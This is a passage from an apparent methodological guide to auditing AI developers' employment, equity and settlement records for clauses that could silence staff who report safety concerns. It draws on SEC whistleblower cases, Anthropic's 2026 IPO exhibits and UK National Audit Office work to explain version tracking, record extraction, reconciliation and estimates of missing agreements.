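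Each country needs its own rows, because employers adapt contracts to local law, which changes at different times in different countries. The British government plans to void clauses that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded to it. The ban will apply to employment contracts as well as settlements, according to Clifford Chance's *NDA reform* (2025). It will cover both confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, according to the firm's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The government was still consulting on the details in April 2026.

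That reform would not protect a researcher who reports a dangerous model. But it will probably lead employers to revise their British templates, and a hurried reader could take a new sentence about harassment to mean that the company has relaxed the whole clause. The auditor should add the date of the legal change to the register and check separately whether the revision includes anything about safety.

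Lawmakers also have to decide whether a new rule applies to contracts people have already signed. Britain may ban non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival, but the government has not said whether existing clauses would lapse. If they did not, the law firm Freshfields warns, the ban could create a "two-tier" workforce. A company that edits only its template creates the same two tiers, and without a register it can't tell which employees are in which tier.

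### When a later document changes an earlier one

People sign more than one document, and a later promotion letter, equity award or separation agreement can change the terms of an earlier one. Knowing which version of an agreement a person signed is therefore not always enough to establish which terms bind them.

A replacement clause states that the new agreement takes the place of earlier ones, and the auditor needs to check which ones it covers. "All prior agreements between the parties" might end an old ban on criticism, while "all prior agreements concerning compensation" would leave it in place. A worker can also lose a protection by signing, for example if the hiring contract allowed reports to government agencies and the separation agreement replaces it without repeating that exception.

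A survival clause keeps chosen duties in force after the agreement ends. Confidentiality usually survives the end of employment, and a company can also list a lifelong ban on criticism. Many separation agreements replace all earlier agreements except for the duties in the original confidentiality agreement.

In a unilateral waiver, the company gives up a right without asking the worker to sign anything, as OpenAI did when it released former staff in 2024. The signed copy doesn't change, so an auditor who reads only contracts would count those people as still bound. Waivers therefore need their own entries in the register, with a list of recipients. The auditor should check who issued each waiver and whether that person had authority, whether the waiver covers affiliated companies, which clauses it names, and whether the company can withdraw it. An auditor could not establish most of these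 details from Google's reported assurance.

To find out which terms bind one person, the auditor reads their documents in date order. For example, an engineer signs UK-2 in 2023 and so accepts its lifelong ban on criticising the company. In 2024 she moves to a new team and signs a contract that has no ban and replaces all earlier agreements. She leaves in 2025 with a separation agreement that preserves her duty of confidentiality. She is now free to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets. If the 2024 contract had lacked the replacement clause, the 2023 ban would probably still apply, even though neither later document mentioned it.

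### Grouping signed copies by their text

A register lists what the company says it sent. The signed copies show whether the register is right, and software can compare thousands of them with the registered versions. Suppose the invented developer has 900 signed contracts from its UK employees.

1. The auditor converts every copy to plain text. Scanned paper needs character recognition, which introduces errors that can look like edits.
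2. The software replaces details that ought to vary, such as names, salaries and start dates, with blanks, and saves the original values in a separate table. That table needs reading too. If the template has a gap for how long a restriction lasts, "12 months" and "for life" will both turn into the same blank.
3. The software groups the copies whose remaining text is identical and matches each group to the register. Say that 306 copies match UK-1, 529 match UK-2 and 50 match UK-3, which leaves 15 that match nothing.
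4. It compares the 15 with one another. Nine turn out to be identical, so they are probably a version missing from the register, perhaps one that a law firm drafted for a small office.
5. It compares each of the other six with the closest registered version, clause by clause, and marks every difference.
6. A person reads the marked differences, along with the whole text of the unregistered version.

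The auditor now knows that at least 529 employees signed a lifelong ban, which the current template does not show. The auditor also knows that six contracts were edited individually. They may contain only a corrected job title, or they may be the negotiated copies that matter most to the audit.

Step 5 needs a way to find the closest version. A common measure takes every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document and counts how many runs the two have in common:

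overlap = (distinct word sequences found in both documents) ÷ (distinct word sequences found in either document)

Under Jaccard similarity, identical texts score 1 and texts with no sequence in common score 0. Andrei Broder used it in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages. It works well for sorting contracts into families, but a high score is poor evidence that two contracts have the same effect.

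Suppose a 4,000-word template has no repeated five-word sequences. It then contains 3,996 of them, since the last one starts at word 3,996. One sentence in the middle reads "The Employee must not criticise the Company during employment." In the signed copy it reads "The Employee must not criticise the Company during or after employment." The two added words break up four of the old sequences and create six new ones. The documents share 3,992 of the 4,002 sequences found in either, an overlap of 99.75%.

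Suppose another copy differs only by an extra page of 200 words about dental insurance at the end. It keeps all 3,996 original sequences and adds 200 new ones, so the overlap is 3,996 ÷ 4,196, or about 95.2%. An auditor who read only the copies that scored below 98% would read about dental insurance and miss the lifelong ban.

Comparing clause by clause fixes most of this. The original sentence alone has five sequences and the altered one has seven. They share four of the eight distinct sequences, so the overlap drops to 50%, which is easy to notice. The software should still show the auditor every changed clause, whatever its score, because inserting "not" in a 300-word clause would barely change the score.

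The comparison described here finds only differences in wording, so it can miss changes in what a clause means. If the company widens its definition of "Confidential Information" to include test results, the clause that forbids disclosing Confidential Information covers more, even though its own wording is the same. The auditor therefore has to check every clause that uses a changed definition. An offer letter that has never changed can also bind people to a handbook that has. Software that analyzes the meaning of every document may help find these changes.

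### Old texts in the SEC's cases

The SEC's cases under Rule 21F-17, which bars impeding reports to the agency, show how long a bad clause can last and how many people can sign it. After its 2015 case against KBR, the agency turned to severance agreements. BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, settled in August 2016. In mid-2013, nearly two years after the rule took effect, it had added a clause to its severance agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. The new version was worse than the old one, so an auditor can't assume that only older agreements have problems.

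About 160 people had signed BlueLinx's severance agreements since August 2011. BlueLinx agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact the former employees among them and tell them that they could go to the SEC without notifying the company and could accept an award.

NeuStar, a technology company in Virginia, settled that December over a non-disparagement clause that covered communications with the SEC. At least 246 departing employees had signed it between August 2011 and May 2015, and anyone who broke it could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. The SEC found that the clause had impeded at least one former employee. NeuStar had dropped the wording soon after the investigation began, but it still had to make reasonable efforts to inform the people who had signed the clause.

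More than 1,000 departing BlackRock employees signed a waiver of whistleblower awards that the asset manager added in October 2011 and used until March 2016. BlackRock settled with the SEC in January 2017. The periods given in SEC settlements can be shorter than the time a text was in use. Rule 21F-17 took effect on 12 August 2011, so the SEC had no reason to count earlier signatures, and a period that begins on that date may reflect when the rule took effect rather than when the contract was first used. An auditor of safety reporting has no such starting point and should go back to the first version.

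The closest parallel to Google's assurance comes from D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager. Its employment agreements barred staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. In 2017 the firm issued a policy making clear that employees could talk to regulators, but it left the agreements uncorrected for years. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, about 400 departing employees also had to sign releases stating that they had made no complaint to any government agency. Despite the policy, the SEC penalised the firm, which paid $10 million in September 2023, though Google's clause raises different legal questions.

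The problem was still common a year later. On 9 September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies, including Equifax, TransUnion and Acadia Healthcare, over agreements in which employees waived whistleblower awards. The penalties ranged from $19,500 to almost $1.4 million and totalled more than $3 million. In January 2025 another hedge fund manager, Two Sigma, settled charges that included requiring departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any agency. The SEC's examiners had warned financial firms about such statements in 2016. Companies with large legal departments had evidently kept using old wording, or had never looked for it.

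### Whether reading the templates is enough

A company might reasonably argue that an auditor should read its templates and not the signed copies. Most people sign the standard text. The copies contain names and salaries, and an auditor would learn nothing new from reading the same contract 529 times. If the signature system prevents either side from editing the text, the template and a list of signers should give the auditor the same information as the copies.

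Much of this argument is right, but it supports reading every template the company has ever used, and companies tend to offer only the current one. An auditor who read only the current employee template at the invented developer would report that nobody has a lifelong ban. An auditor who had all three registered versions and a list of who signed which would get close to the true figure, but would still miss the nine copies of the unregistered version and the six individual edits, because no template shows them.

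Reading 15 unusual contracts takes a day or two, and software can confirm that the other 885 match a template without anyone seeing a salary. The company can run the comparison on its own machines while the auditor watches, which should answer most privacy objections. But the company can't reasonably offer the template as proof of what people signed. The current template is good evidence of what the next hire will sign. For everyone else, the auditor needs the older versions and a way to establish which version each person signed.

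## Where the records are kept and how to extract them

No single company system is likely to show which version of every document each person signed, so an auditor has to combine the lists of people, signatures, share grants and payments that different departments keep. Most AI developers will have some form of the seven sources below, although a small company may keep several of them in spreadsheets.

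| Source | Fields to request |
|---|---|
| Personnel system | Worker number, current and past names, employing company, country, team, type of worker, dates of every hire, transfer and departure, recorded reason for leaving |
| Electronic-signature log | Document number, template and version, sender, recipient's email address, covering message, deadline, times sent, opened, signed, declined or cancelled |
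| Contract archive | File number, document type, parties, signature date, upload date, folder, attachments, record of deletions |
| Equity platform | Holder number, grant number, plan, issuing company, version of the award agreement, date accepted, vested and unvested amounts, forfeitures and repurchases with reasons |
| Payroll and supplier payments | Worker or supplier number, paying company, date, amount, payment code, invoice description, approver |
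| Legal department's case list | Case number, type of dispute, other party, dates opened and closed, outside law firm, whether a signed agreement exists and where it is |
| Board minutes | Date, company, plan or amendment approved, documents attached, powers given to officers or committees |

### People and signatures

The personnel system is the natural place to start because it lists the people whose documents the auditor needs to find. It should also show which company employed each person, which matters because someone who moves from a London subsidiary to the American parent usually signs a new contract and may still owe duties under the old one. But the system rarely shows what anyone signed, and it records reasons for leaving in crude categories. "Voluntary" can cover both a researcher who moved abroad for family reasons and one who resigned in protest at a model release.

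Some personnel systems give a rehired worker a new number, so one person looks like two. Others reopen the old record and overwrite the first leaving date, which removes the clue that a separation agreement may exist. Staff in foreign offices are also commonly missing from the records. A developer with five people in Seoul may employ them through a local firm, and headquarters may have no personnel record for them.

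The electronic-signature log is usually the best evidence of which text a person received and when. It can also include documents that nobody signed. When someone refuses an exit agreement, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, there is no signed copy, but the log should still list a declined or expired request. It may also include the covering message and the deadline. If OpenAI sent its exit papers through such a system, the seven-day limit would have appeared as an expiry date.

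Paper contracts and PDFs sent by email do not appear in this log. Recruiters and lawyers may also have separate accounts, so the auditor should ask the finance department how many the company pays for. A change of vendor can cause a lasting loss of records, because companies tend to move the signed documents to the new system and leave behind the history of refusals, reminders and deadlines.

The contract archive holds the signed text, including scans of paper contracts from before the company adopted electronic signatures. Its document types depend on the labels people typed when they uploaded the files, so an auditor who searches for "separation agreement" will miss one named "letter final 2". It is better to ask for a list of every file and sort it afterwards. Attachments often go missing, for example when somebody saves an offer letter without the confidentiality agreement that came with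 it. The oldest contracts may be in boxes at a storage firm, and those of an acquired start-up may still be in the folder its lawyers prepared for the sale.

### Equity, payments and disputes

The equity platform is the software that holds the equity ledger, the record of who received shares, options or units and what became of them. Award agreements may not contain the same information. EquipmentShare's *Global Notice of Restricted Stock Unit Award* (2025), a template from an American company that rents out construction equipment, has only the words "See Carta" in the spaces for the person's name, the number of units and the grant date. Carta is a brand of equity software, but the template defines the name to mean whichever equity software the company currently uses. Part of each person's contract is therefore in a database that the company can replace, and if the company loses data when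 it changes vendors, the agreement alone won't show what the person received.

The same template shows what else to request. Staff can accept an award through the company intranet or another firm's website, so the acceptance may be recorded on the equity platform but not in the signature log. People outside the United States may have an addendum for their country. Before receiving any shares, holders must agree to join the stockholders' agreement in force at the time, and they need the company's written consent to sell. The auditor should ask for every request to sell and the company's answer, because evidence of OpenAI's threat to exclude a former employee from share sales would be in those records, not in the list of cancelled units.

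Former staff can remain on the platform for years, so it may list people whom the personnel department has archived. At EquipmentShare, for example, units vest only once the company goes public or is bought, but someone who has already served long enough can leave before then and keep a claim. Most forfeitures will be routine, since people who leave normally lose their unvested units. The auditor should ask separately for cancellations of vested holdings, because even one deserves an explanation. The request should also name every company in the group that issues equity.

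Payment records help auditors find contractors. A person who works through their own company may appear only as a supplier. A staffing firm may send a single invoice for forty people, in which case the auditor needs the timesheets to identify them. Small foreign offices often use a local payroll bureau, whose records the auditor has to request separately. Payment records can also point to settlements that appear in no archive.

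The legal department's case list may be the only record that links a dispute to the agreement that ended it. The company may treat its case descriptions as privileged, so the auditor can begin by asking only for the case number, the dates, the type of dispute and whether a signed agreement exists. Disputes that the personnel department settled without a lawyer won't be on the list, and an outside law firm may keep its own list.

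Board minutes show when directors approved an equity plan, and the attached papers should include the approved text. These records can also show who received the power to cancel or buy back shares. Directors often approve plans by signing a written consent instead of meeting, so a request for "minutes" should include written consents and committee records. It should also cover affiliated companies' records, because OpenAI's power to cancel vested units came from a holding company.

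### Writing an extraction that someone else can repeat

An extraction is a copy of selected records from a system. A different person should be able to follow the same instructions and get the same rows, so the auditor writes down the following:

1. The period, with exact dates. It should start when the company was founded and end on a day that has already passed.
2. The name of every legal entity, including ones that the company has closed or sold.
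3. The kinds of record to include: current, former, archived and cancelled, plus deleted ones if the system retains them.
4. The fields, and the full text of the query or a picture of every filter on the screen.
5. Who ran the query, at what time, and how many rows it returned.

One line in a query can change the result completely. The hypothetical company with 800 current and 300 former staff might run this one:

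```
SELECT worker_number, employing_company, hire_date, leaving_date
FROM workers
WHERE hire_date <= '2026-11-30'
AND status = 'active'
```

The query returns 800 rows with its last line and 1,100 without it. Ready-made reports in personnel software often include a condition like this by default, and an administrator who clicks a button marked "All workers" may never see it. The auditor should read the query before looking at the results.

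The auditor also checks that no rows have been lost by recording the number of rows in the system, in the exported file and in the analysis software. All three should match. In 2020 Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests out of its daily figures because an old spreadsheet format had run out of rows. Modern Excel has a limit of 1,048,576 rows, which a large company's signature log could reach if it adds a row for each reminder and each time someone opens a document.

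Company systems change during the audit. If somebody enters two late hires and backdates them to November, a query that returned 1,100 rows one day will return 1,102 the next. The auditor should keep the original file and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A second person can then rerun the query and explain the two extra rows.

The auditor should watch the administrator log in, set the filters, run the query and save the file to a folder that only the auditor can change. Some administrators will take this as a sign of distrust, but an auditor who receives the spreadsheet by email later cannot tell whether somebody removed a row, and watching takes less time than checking afterwards. Watching won't reveal records deleted before the export, so the request should include the system's deletion log.

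### Matching one person's records

The files from these systems seldom share one identifier. Email addresses are unreliable because a company closes a worker's address when they leave and sends the exit papers to a personal one. Names change, and two people can have the same name. The permanent worker number is the best choice if the company never reuses it, but contractors may not have one. The company therefore prepares a crosswalk, a list that matches each person's identifiers across systems.

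Here are the records of one former engineer at the invented developer whose version register appears earlier. The crosswalk gives her the code P-0417.

| System | Her identifier there | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract archive | File C-311, under her consultancy's name | 1 February 2021 | Signed UK-C1, the contractor template |
| Supplier payments | Supplier 20881 | February to August 2021 | Seven monthly invoices |
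| Electronic-signature log | Personal email address | 20 August 2021 | Signed UK-1, the employee template |
| Personnel system | Employee 1187 | 1 September 2021 | Hired as an employee |
| Equity platform | Holder 932 | 4 October 2021 | Accepted a grant of 2,000 units |
| Personnel system | Employee 1187 | 29 March 2024 | Resigned |
| Equity platform | Holder 932 | 29 March 2024 | Forfeited 750 unvested units |

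An auditor who started with employee 1187 and didn't connect her to supplier 20881 would find UK-1, which bans criticism only during employment, and would conclude that she has been free to criticise the company since she resigned. Her supplier record leads to UK-C1, which bans criticism for life. Whether that ban still applies depends on whether UK-1 replaced her earlier agreements.

Making that connection may take a tax number, a date of birth or bank details, but the auditor doesn't need to see them. Company staff can use them to build the crosswalk while the auditor watches the method and checks a few matches by hand. Staff can then leave these details out of the files they hand over.

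### Replacing names with codes

Codes such as P-0417 let the auditor follow one person through every system without knowing who that person is. European data-protection law calls this pseudonymisation and generally still treats the coded records as personal data, because whoever holds the crosswalk can reverse the codes. The company therefore needs a lawful reason to share the records, and should share only the fields the audit requires. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. A contract auditor should not rely on this ruling, because a signed copy that mentions the head of a named safety team identifies its signer to anyone who knows the company.

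The codes should be random rather than made by running each employee number through a hash function, which turns a number such as 1187 into a long string of characters. A company has only a few thousand employee numbers, so anyone who knows the method could calculate the string for every number in seconds and match each code to an employee number. The files should keep exact dates, even though they make people easier to identify, because the auditor needs them to work out which template each person received.

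It is safer for an outside law firm or another third party to keep the crosswalk than for the company's managers to keep it. Managers could see whose contracts the auditor asks for, which could expose a person who had spoken to the auditor in confidence. The company still has to retrieve paper copies by name, so the auditor should request them in batches large enough to hide any individual. For staff in Europe, the simplest arrangement is to leave the records on company machines in Europe and have the auditor inspect them there, which avoids most of the rules on sending personal data abroad.

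### What Anthropic's share sale made public

An auditor can get some documents without the company's help. A company that offers shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC and attaches important documents as exhibits. The auditor can download these exhibits and check whether the company supplied the same texts.

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). On 7 October it had still not made public its investors' rights agreement or the agreement governing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The company filed both agreements as exhibits to its registration statement on 26 October.

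Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, sorts the 33 Anthropic IPO exhibits by number. Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 are charters and bylaws. Exhibits 10.1 to 10.14 are material contracts, including equity plans, severance terms, a stockholders' agreement and a donation-matching document. The last is easily overlooked but relevant because a company could attach conditions to a matched gift, as it can to shares. Exhibit 21.1 lists subsidiaries, which an auditor can compare with the legal entities named in each extraction. Rijo's list includes no standard confidentiality agreement or exit agreement for ordinary staff.

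Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a new class of stock, Class E, which the company will issue to employees other than its co-founders. These shares carry a vote on certain limited matters but no economic rights. Rijo reports that holders lose them if they go to work for a competitor.

That term is most likely in the new charter. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a company's charter normally sets out the powers and restrictions of each class of stock, though it can leave some details to other documents. An auditor could open the wrong charter, because Exhibit 3.1 in the amended filing is the one from Anthropic's time as a private company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) links to the old and new charters separately. Anthropic planned to authorise Class E only when the share sale closed, so the old charter should contain nothing about it.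 The auditor should find the charter that took effect at closing, then read the stockholders' agreement and the equity plans for anything that defines a competitor or adds another way to lose the shares.

As reported, this is a weak deterrent to speaking up, because it applies to joining a rival, not to reporting a danger, and a person who loses Class E shares loses no money. Losing the vote may still matter to staff who care how the company handles safety, because *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The wording would matter more if "competitor" included an organisation that tests AI models, or if the company could decide who counts as one.

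The filing has several versions. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, almost five months before the public filing. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 2 November, and the final prospectus later that month. Exhibits can change between versions, so an auditor should record the filing date along with the exhibit number. State records can go back further. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes obtaining the charter and its past versions from the State of Delaware while the company was still private.

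### Why ordinary staff contracts are missing

Item 601 of Regulation S-K lists the exhibits that the SEC requires companies to file to inform investors. A company must file its charter and bylaws, and any material contract outside the ordinary course of business. "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. Most contracts that a business of its kind would ordinarily sign are exempt, so an engineer's offer letter is unlikely to be filed.

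Pay arrangements have stricter rules. A company must file any management contract or pay plan that covers a director or one of the top executives named in its pay disclosures. Unless they are immaterial in amount or significance, it must also file those that cover other executive officers and any equity plan that shareholders have not approved, even if only ordinary employees take part in the plan. This is why the exhibits include equity plans but usually not confidentiality agreements. A severance plan in the exhibits may apply only to executives, so the auditor has to check who is eligible.

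Even where the rule covers a document, the public filing may be incomplete. A company with many nearly identical contracts can file one and list how the others differ. It can leave out personal details, and Item 601(b)(10)(iv) lets it redact terms that are immaterial and that it treats as private or confidential. Rijo found large redactions in Anthropic's commercial agreements, including chip prices and revenue targets. The list of subsidiaries can omit those that would be insignificant even if combined, so a small research office abroad may not appear.

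A lifelong ban on criticism could stop a researcher from reporting a dangerous model and still be immaterial to investors, so the absence of a clause from the exhibits is no evidence that staff haven't signed it. The exhibits are more useful for catching omissions. If a company has filed four equity plans but gives the auditor only three, the auditor knows one is missing and can read the filed copy.

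### Other developers' filings

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its registration statement is public, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) draws on it for the terms of a computing contract between SpaceX and Anthropic. For xAI's staff, the statement is the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's filing, but its exhibits describe the parent company and may not include award agreements that xAI issued before SpaceX bought it.

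Parekh writes that OpenAI had also filed a draft by June, and its listing is now expected in 2027. Companies that file confidentially must generally publish their registration statement at least 15 days before they start presenting the offer to investors. Outsiders should then be able to see OpenAI's current equity plans, though not necessarily the holding-company papers from 2023.

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have been public companies for years and file their stock plans and standard award forms with the SEC. Those filings did not reveal the lifelong ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's British contracts or the agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams signed when she left Meta.

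## How to show that nothing is missing

If a company supplies three equity plans and an auditor finds a fourth in a public filing, the auditor has found one omission. To conclude that nothing else is missing, the auditor has to show that two lists are complete, one of the people who have worked for the company and one of the documents that bind them.

A list can be incomplete even if every entry is accurate. *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on evidence in audits of American public companies, treats accuracy and completeness as separate claims. A company that publishes accounts claims both that its recorded transactions happened and that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them.

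Sampling can check only the first claim, because a sample drawn from a list can't include items missing from the list. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, explains that an auditor can't detect unrecorded unpaid bills by sampling the recorded ones, and should select from a source that would include them, such as later cash payments.

Every test of completeness needs a second record, preferably one that different people made for a different purpose. Comparing the two records and explaining every difference is called reconciliation.

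### Counting people

The simplest reconciliation checks whether the list of people adds up:

opening headcount + hires − departures = closing headcount

If the hypothetical company with 800 current staff had 650 a year earlier, and its personnel system lists 210 hires and 52 departures since then, it should now have 808. Eight people have gone without a departure record. The auditor compares the worker numbers and finds that five of them moved to a foreign subsidiary that keeps its own records. The other three left after disputes, and somebody moved their files to a restricted folder that the query couldn't read.

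The headcounts should come from payroll, and the hires and departures from the personnel system. If all four figures come from the personnel system, deleting a person's record removes them from both sides and the equation still balances. Annual totals can also miss people who stay only briefly. A researcher who joined in January and left in June appears in neither the opening nor the closing headcount, so the annual equation balances even if her hire and departure are both missing, but monthly payroll figures would include her.

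The same arithmetic works for shares. The former engineer P-0417 accepted 2,000 units and forfeited 750 unvested ones when she resigned, so she should have 1,250 left unless she sold some. If the equity ledger shows 1,100 and no sale, the company has to explain what happened to the other 150.

### Matching people to documents

Once the list of people is sound, the auditor can make a grid with a row for each person and a column for each kind of document. The version register and the company's procedures show which documents each person should have. Here are four rows for the invented developer, which offers an exit agreement to everyone who leaves with equity.

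| Person | Hiring contract | Equity award agreement | Exit agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-0417, resigned in 2024 | Found | Found | Not found |
| P-0592, current employee | Found | Not expected | Not expected |
| P-0733, dismissed in 2025 | Found | Found | Not found |
| P-0810, current agency worker | Not found | Not expected | Not expected |

Software can fill in most of a grid like this, and a person then investigates every "not found". P-0810's contract is with a staffing firm, so the auditor asks for that firm's standard terms. The personnel department says it forgot to send P-0417 the exit papers, and the signature log supports this because it contains no request, signed or declined. Nobody can explain the "not found" for P-0733.

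An auditor shouldn't accept "we never had one" without a record to support it. The auditor also shouldn't use the archive's contents to decide which documents to expect, because any kind of document the company had lost for everybody would then have no column in the grid. The grid also can't reveal a kind of document that nobody thought to include. KBR's witness statement, for example, would have had no column, because the personnel department didn't issue it.

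The auditor can catch some of these by also working from the documents back to the lists. Suppose the equity ledger has 640 grants and the archive has signed agreements for 628 of them, so 12 agreements are missing. The auditor then starts from the archive and finds 631 agreements, including three that match no grant in the ledger and that a check from the ledger alone would have missed. The company may have mistyped a number, or cancelled three grants and deleted the entries.

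### Payments, former staff and court records

Settlements are the hardest documents to list because both sides have usually promised not to mention them. But most of them cost the company money, and the finance department has to record the payment even if the legal department keeps the agreement secret.

The auditor asks for every payment to a former worker after their last ordinary pay date, every one-off payment to a current worker outside the bonus and expenses schemes, and every payment to a law firm that doesn't normally act for the company. At the invented developer, the third list includes £60,000 paid to a small employment law firm that had represented P-0733, three weeks after her dismissal. The company's outside lawyers had drafted the settlement and kept the only signed copy.

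Searching one company's accounts may not be enough to find every settlement. The UK National Audit Office's *Confidentiality clauses and special severance payments* (2013) describes a local health trust that agreed a severance package without seeking the Treasury approval it needed. The Department of Health learned of the deal only when the trust closed and the bill passed to the department. The trust's share was £30,000, half the package, and a local government organisation was to pay the other half, which needed no approval. At an AI developer, the other payer could be a parent company, an insurer or a law firm that holds money for its client. Some settlements involve no payment, for example if the company lets a worker keep unvested shares in return for silence. The auditor would have to look for those in the equity ledger.

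Former staff can supply names that don't depend on any company record. The National Audit Office asked Public Concern at Work, a whistleblowing charity, and Patients First, a campaign group, to help it find people who had signed or been offered agreements. One of these people had reported financial mismanagement at a council for five years. The council paid £500 for a promise "not to publicise any of [their] whistleblowing complaints" from this person, who could still report crimes to the police and other official bodies. The office classifies clauses that prevent publication of existing whistleblowing complaints among those most likely to count as gagging. Councils don't need the Treasury's approval for severance payments, so a search of Treasury files would not have led to this agreement.

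A person who has promised to keep an agreement's existence secret may break that promise by telling an auditor about it. The company should waive the promise in writing before the auditor contacts anyone. The auditor should then check the names in large batches, as with requests for paper copies.

The auditor can also search court records for cases that name the company or any of its affiliates, because a lawsuit that a worker filed and then withdrew often ended in a settlement. The search will usually miss disputes that went straight to arbitration, unless one side asked a court to order the arbitration or enforce the result.

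One name missing from the company's list proves that the list is incomplete, but finding every checked name on the list is much weaker evidence that it is complete. If former staff and court records supply 12 names and the company has listed all 12, it may still have omitted people who never sued and never spoke to anyone.

### What the company's own word is worth

Most of these records come from the company under audit. AS 1105, the standard for using such information, applies to audits of financial accounts, but an auditor of employment contracts can agree to follow it. It requires the auditor to test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the company's controls over them, and to judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. For a list of settlements, testing the list itself is better. The control would probably be a lawyer adding each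 case to the list, and the auditor is trying to find out whether the lawyer always did.

A newer paragraph of AS 1105, 10A, covers electronic information that the company received from someone else and passed on to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. This applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). In a contract audit, it would cover a spreadsheet of grants that an equity-software vendor sent to the company, or an outside law firm's list of cases. The easiest test is to get a second copy directly from the vendor or law firm. Under AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly or if it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company.

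Under AS 1105, questioning company staff does not by itself provide sufficient evidence. If two sources disagree, the auditor has to do whatever work is necessary to resolve the matter. So if the head of personnel says there were no settlements in 2025, the auditor still has to find out what the £60,000 payment was for.

Auditors also ask managers to sign a statement that they have handed over everything. The PCAOB counts this statement as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. It can still be useful, because it confirms what managers have told the auditor, reduces the chance of a misunderstanding, and may prompt managers to check before they sign. The wording should be specific, because "We have provided all relevant agreements" lets the signer decide what is relevant. A better version lists the companies in the group, the period, the systems and law firms that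 staff searched, and the documents that the company knows about but has withheld.

The heads of the legal, personnel and finance departments should each sign for their own records, because a chief executive can't know what is in all of them. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision on vested equity, although he had signed the OpenAI papers that contained it. A signature shows who is responsible for a statement but is weak evidence that the signer knew it was true.

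### Estimating how many are missing

If the auditor has two lists of the same thing, they can use the overlap to estimate how many items are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the invented developer's legal department lists 40 settlements, and the auditor's search of payments finds 50. After matching names, 32 turn out to be on both lists. The auditor now knows of 58 settlements:

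40 + 50 − 32 = 58

The search of payments found 32 of the 40 settlements on the legal list, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the settlements that exist, then its 50 are 80% of the total, and the total is 62.5. The general formula gives the same answer:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (40 × 50) ÷ 32 = 62.5

So there are about 62 settlements, and four or five are on neither list. The estimate is rough even if every assumption holds. A standard formula for random error gives a 95% range from the 58 already known to about 68.

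This method's most important assumption is that being left off one list doesn't make a settlement more likely to be left off the other. That is reasonable when counting fish, but much less so when counting settlements that someone may want to hide. Suppose the general counsel personally handled another 20 sensitive settlements, kept them off the legal list and paid them through an outside law firm under the heading "professional fees". The true total might then be 82, but the auditor would still have lists of 40 and 50 with an overlap of 32, and would estimate 62.

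The same thing happens, less severely, if sensitive settlements are merely harder to find. In the next example, each list includes 80% of the routine settlements and 20% of the sensitive ones.

| Type | Actual number | Legal list | Payments list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Sensitive | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | About 74 |

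The formula's estimate is about a quarter too low when all the settlements are pooled. It is correct when the formula is applied to each type separately, but the auditor would have to know each settlement's type. The estimate for sensitive settlements also depends on an overlap of only two. If one more settlement had happened to be on both lists, that estimate would have dropped from 50 to 33.

The formula can also overestimate. If the auditor fails to recognise four of the 32 matches, perhaps because the payments went to law firms and not to the workers, the overlap drops to 28 and the estimate rises to about 71. Entries that aren't settlements, such as a late bonus, can also raise it.

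Before using the formula, the auditor should find out how each list was compiled. If the finance department identifies settlements by copying the legal department's list, the two lists will match and the formula will give an estimate of zero missing settlements. An estimate well above the known number is a good reason to keep searching. An estimate close to it is reassuring only if the people who could hide an item from one list had no influence over the other.

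### The National Audit Office's list

In 2013 the National Audit Office investigated whether public bodies were using compromise agreements, as British settlement agreements were then known, to silence staff. It had to build its own list of the agreements because no central record existed and the departments it examined could not say how many they had signed.

The office used special severance payments as a substitute, because they often accompany an agreement. These payments exceed what a departing worker is owed by law or contract, and departments generally needed the Treasury's approval to make them. The Treasury had no list of approvals either. It supplied some 5,000 emails, and the auditors opened each one to check its date and contents. They counted 1,053 approvals, worth £28.4 million, over the three years to March 2013.

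This list had known gaps. Some Treasury teams kept separate files and did not share them. Some bodies paid without asking the Treasury, either because they had permission to or by mistake. Payments agreed through a judge's mediation had not gone to the Treasury for approval. The list could also include cases that did not belong, because the files did not always show whether the Treasury had approved the payment or whether the department had later dropped the case.

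From four departments the office then requested 72 agreements. The numbers cover each department and its related bodies.

| Department | Requested | Supplied | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Local Government | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Education | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Health | 23 | 12 | 12 |
| Defence | 21 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 72 | 44 | 50 |

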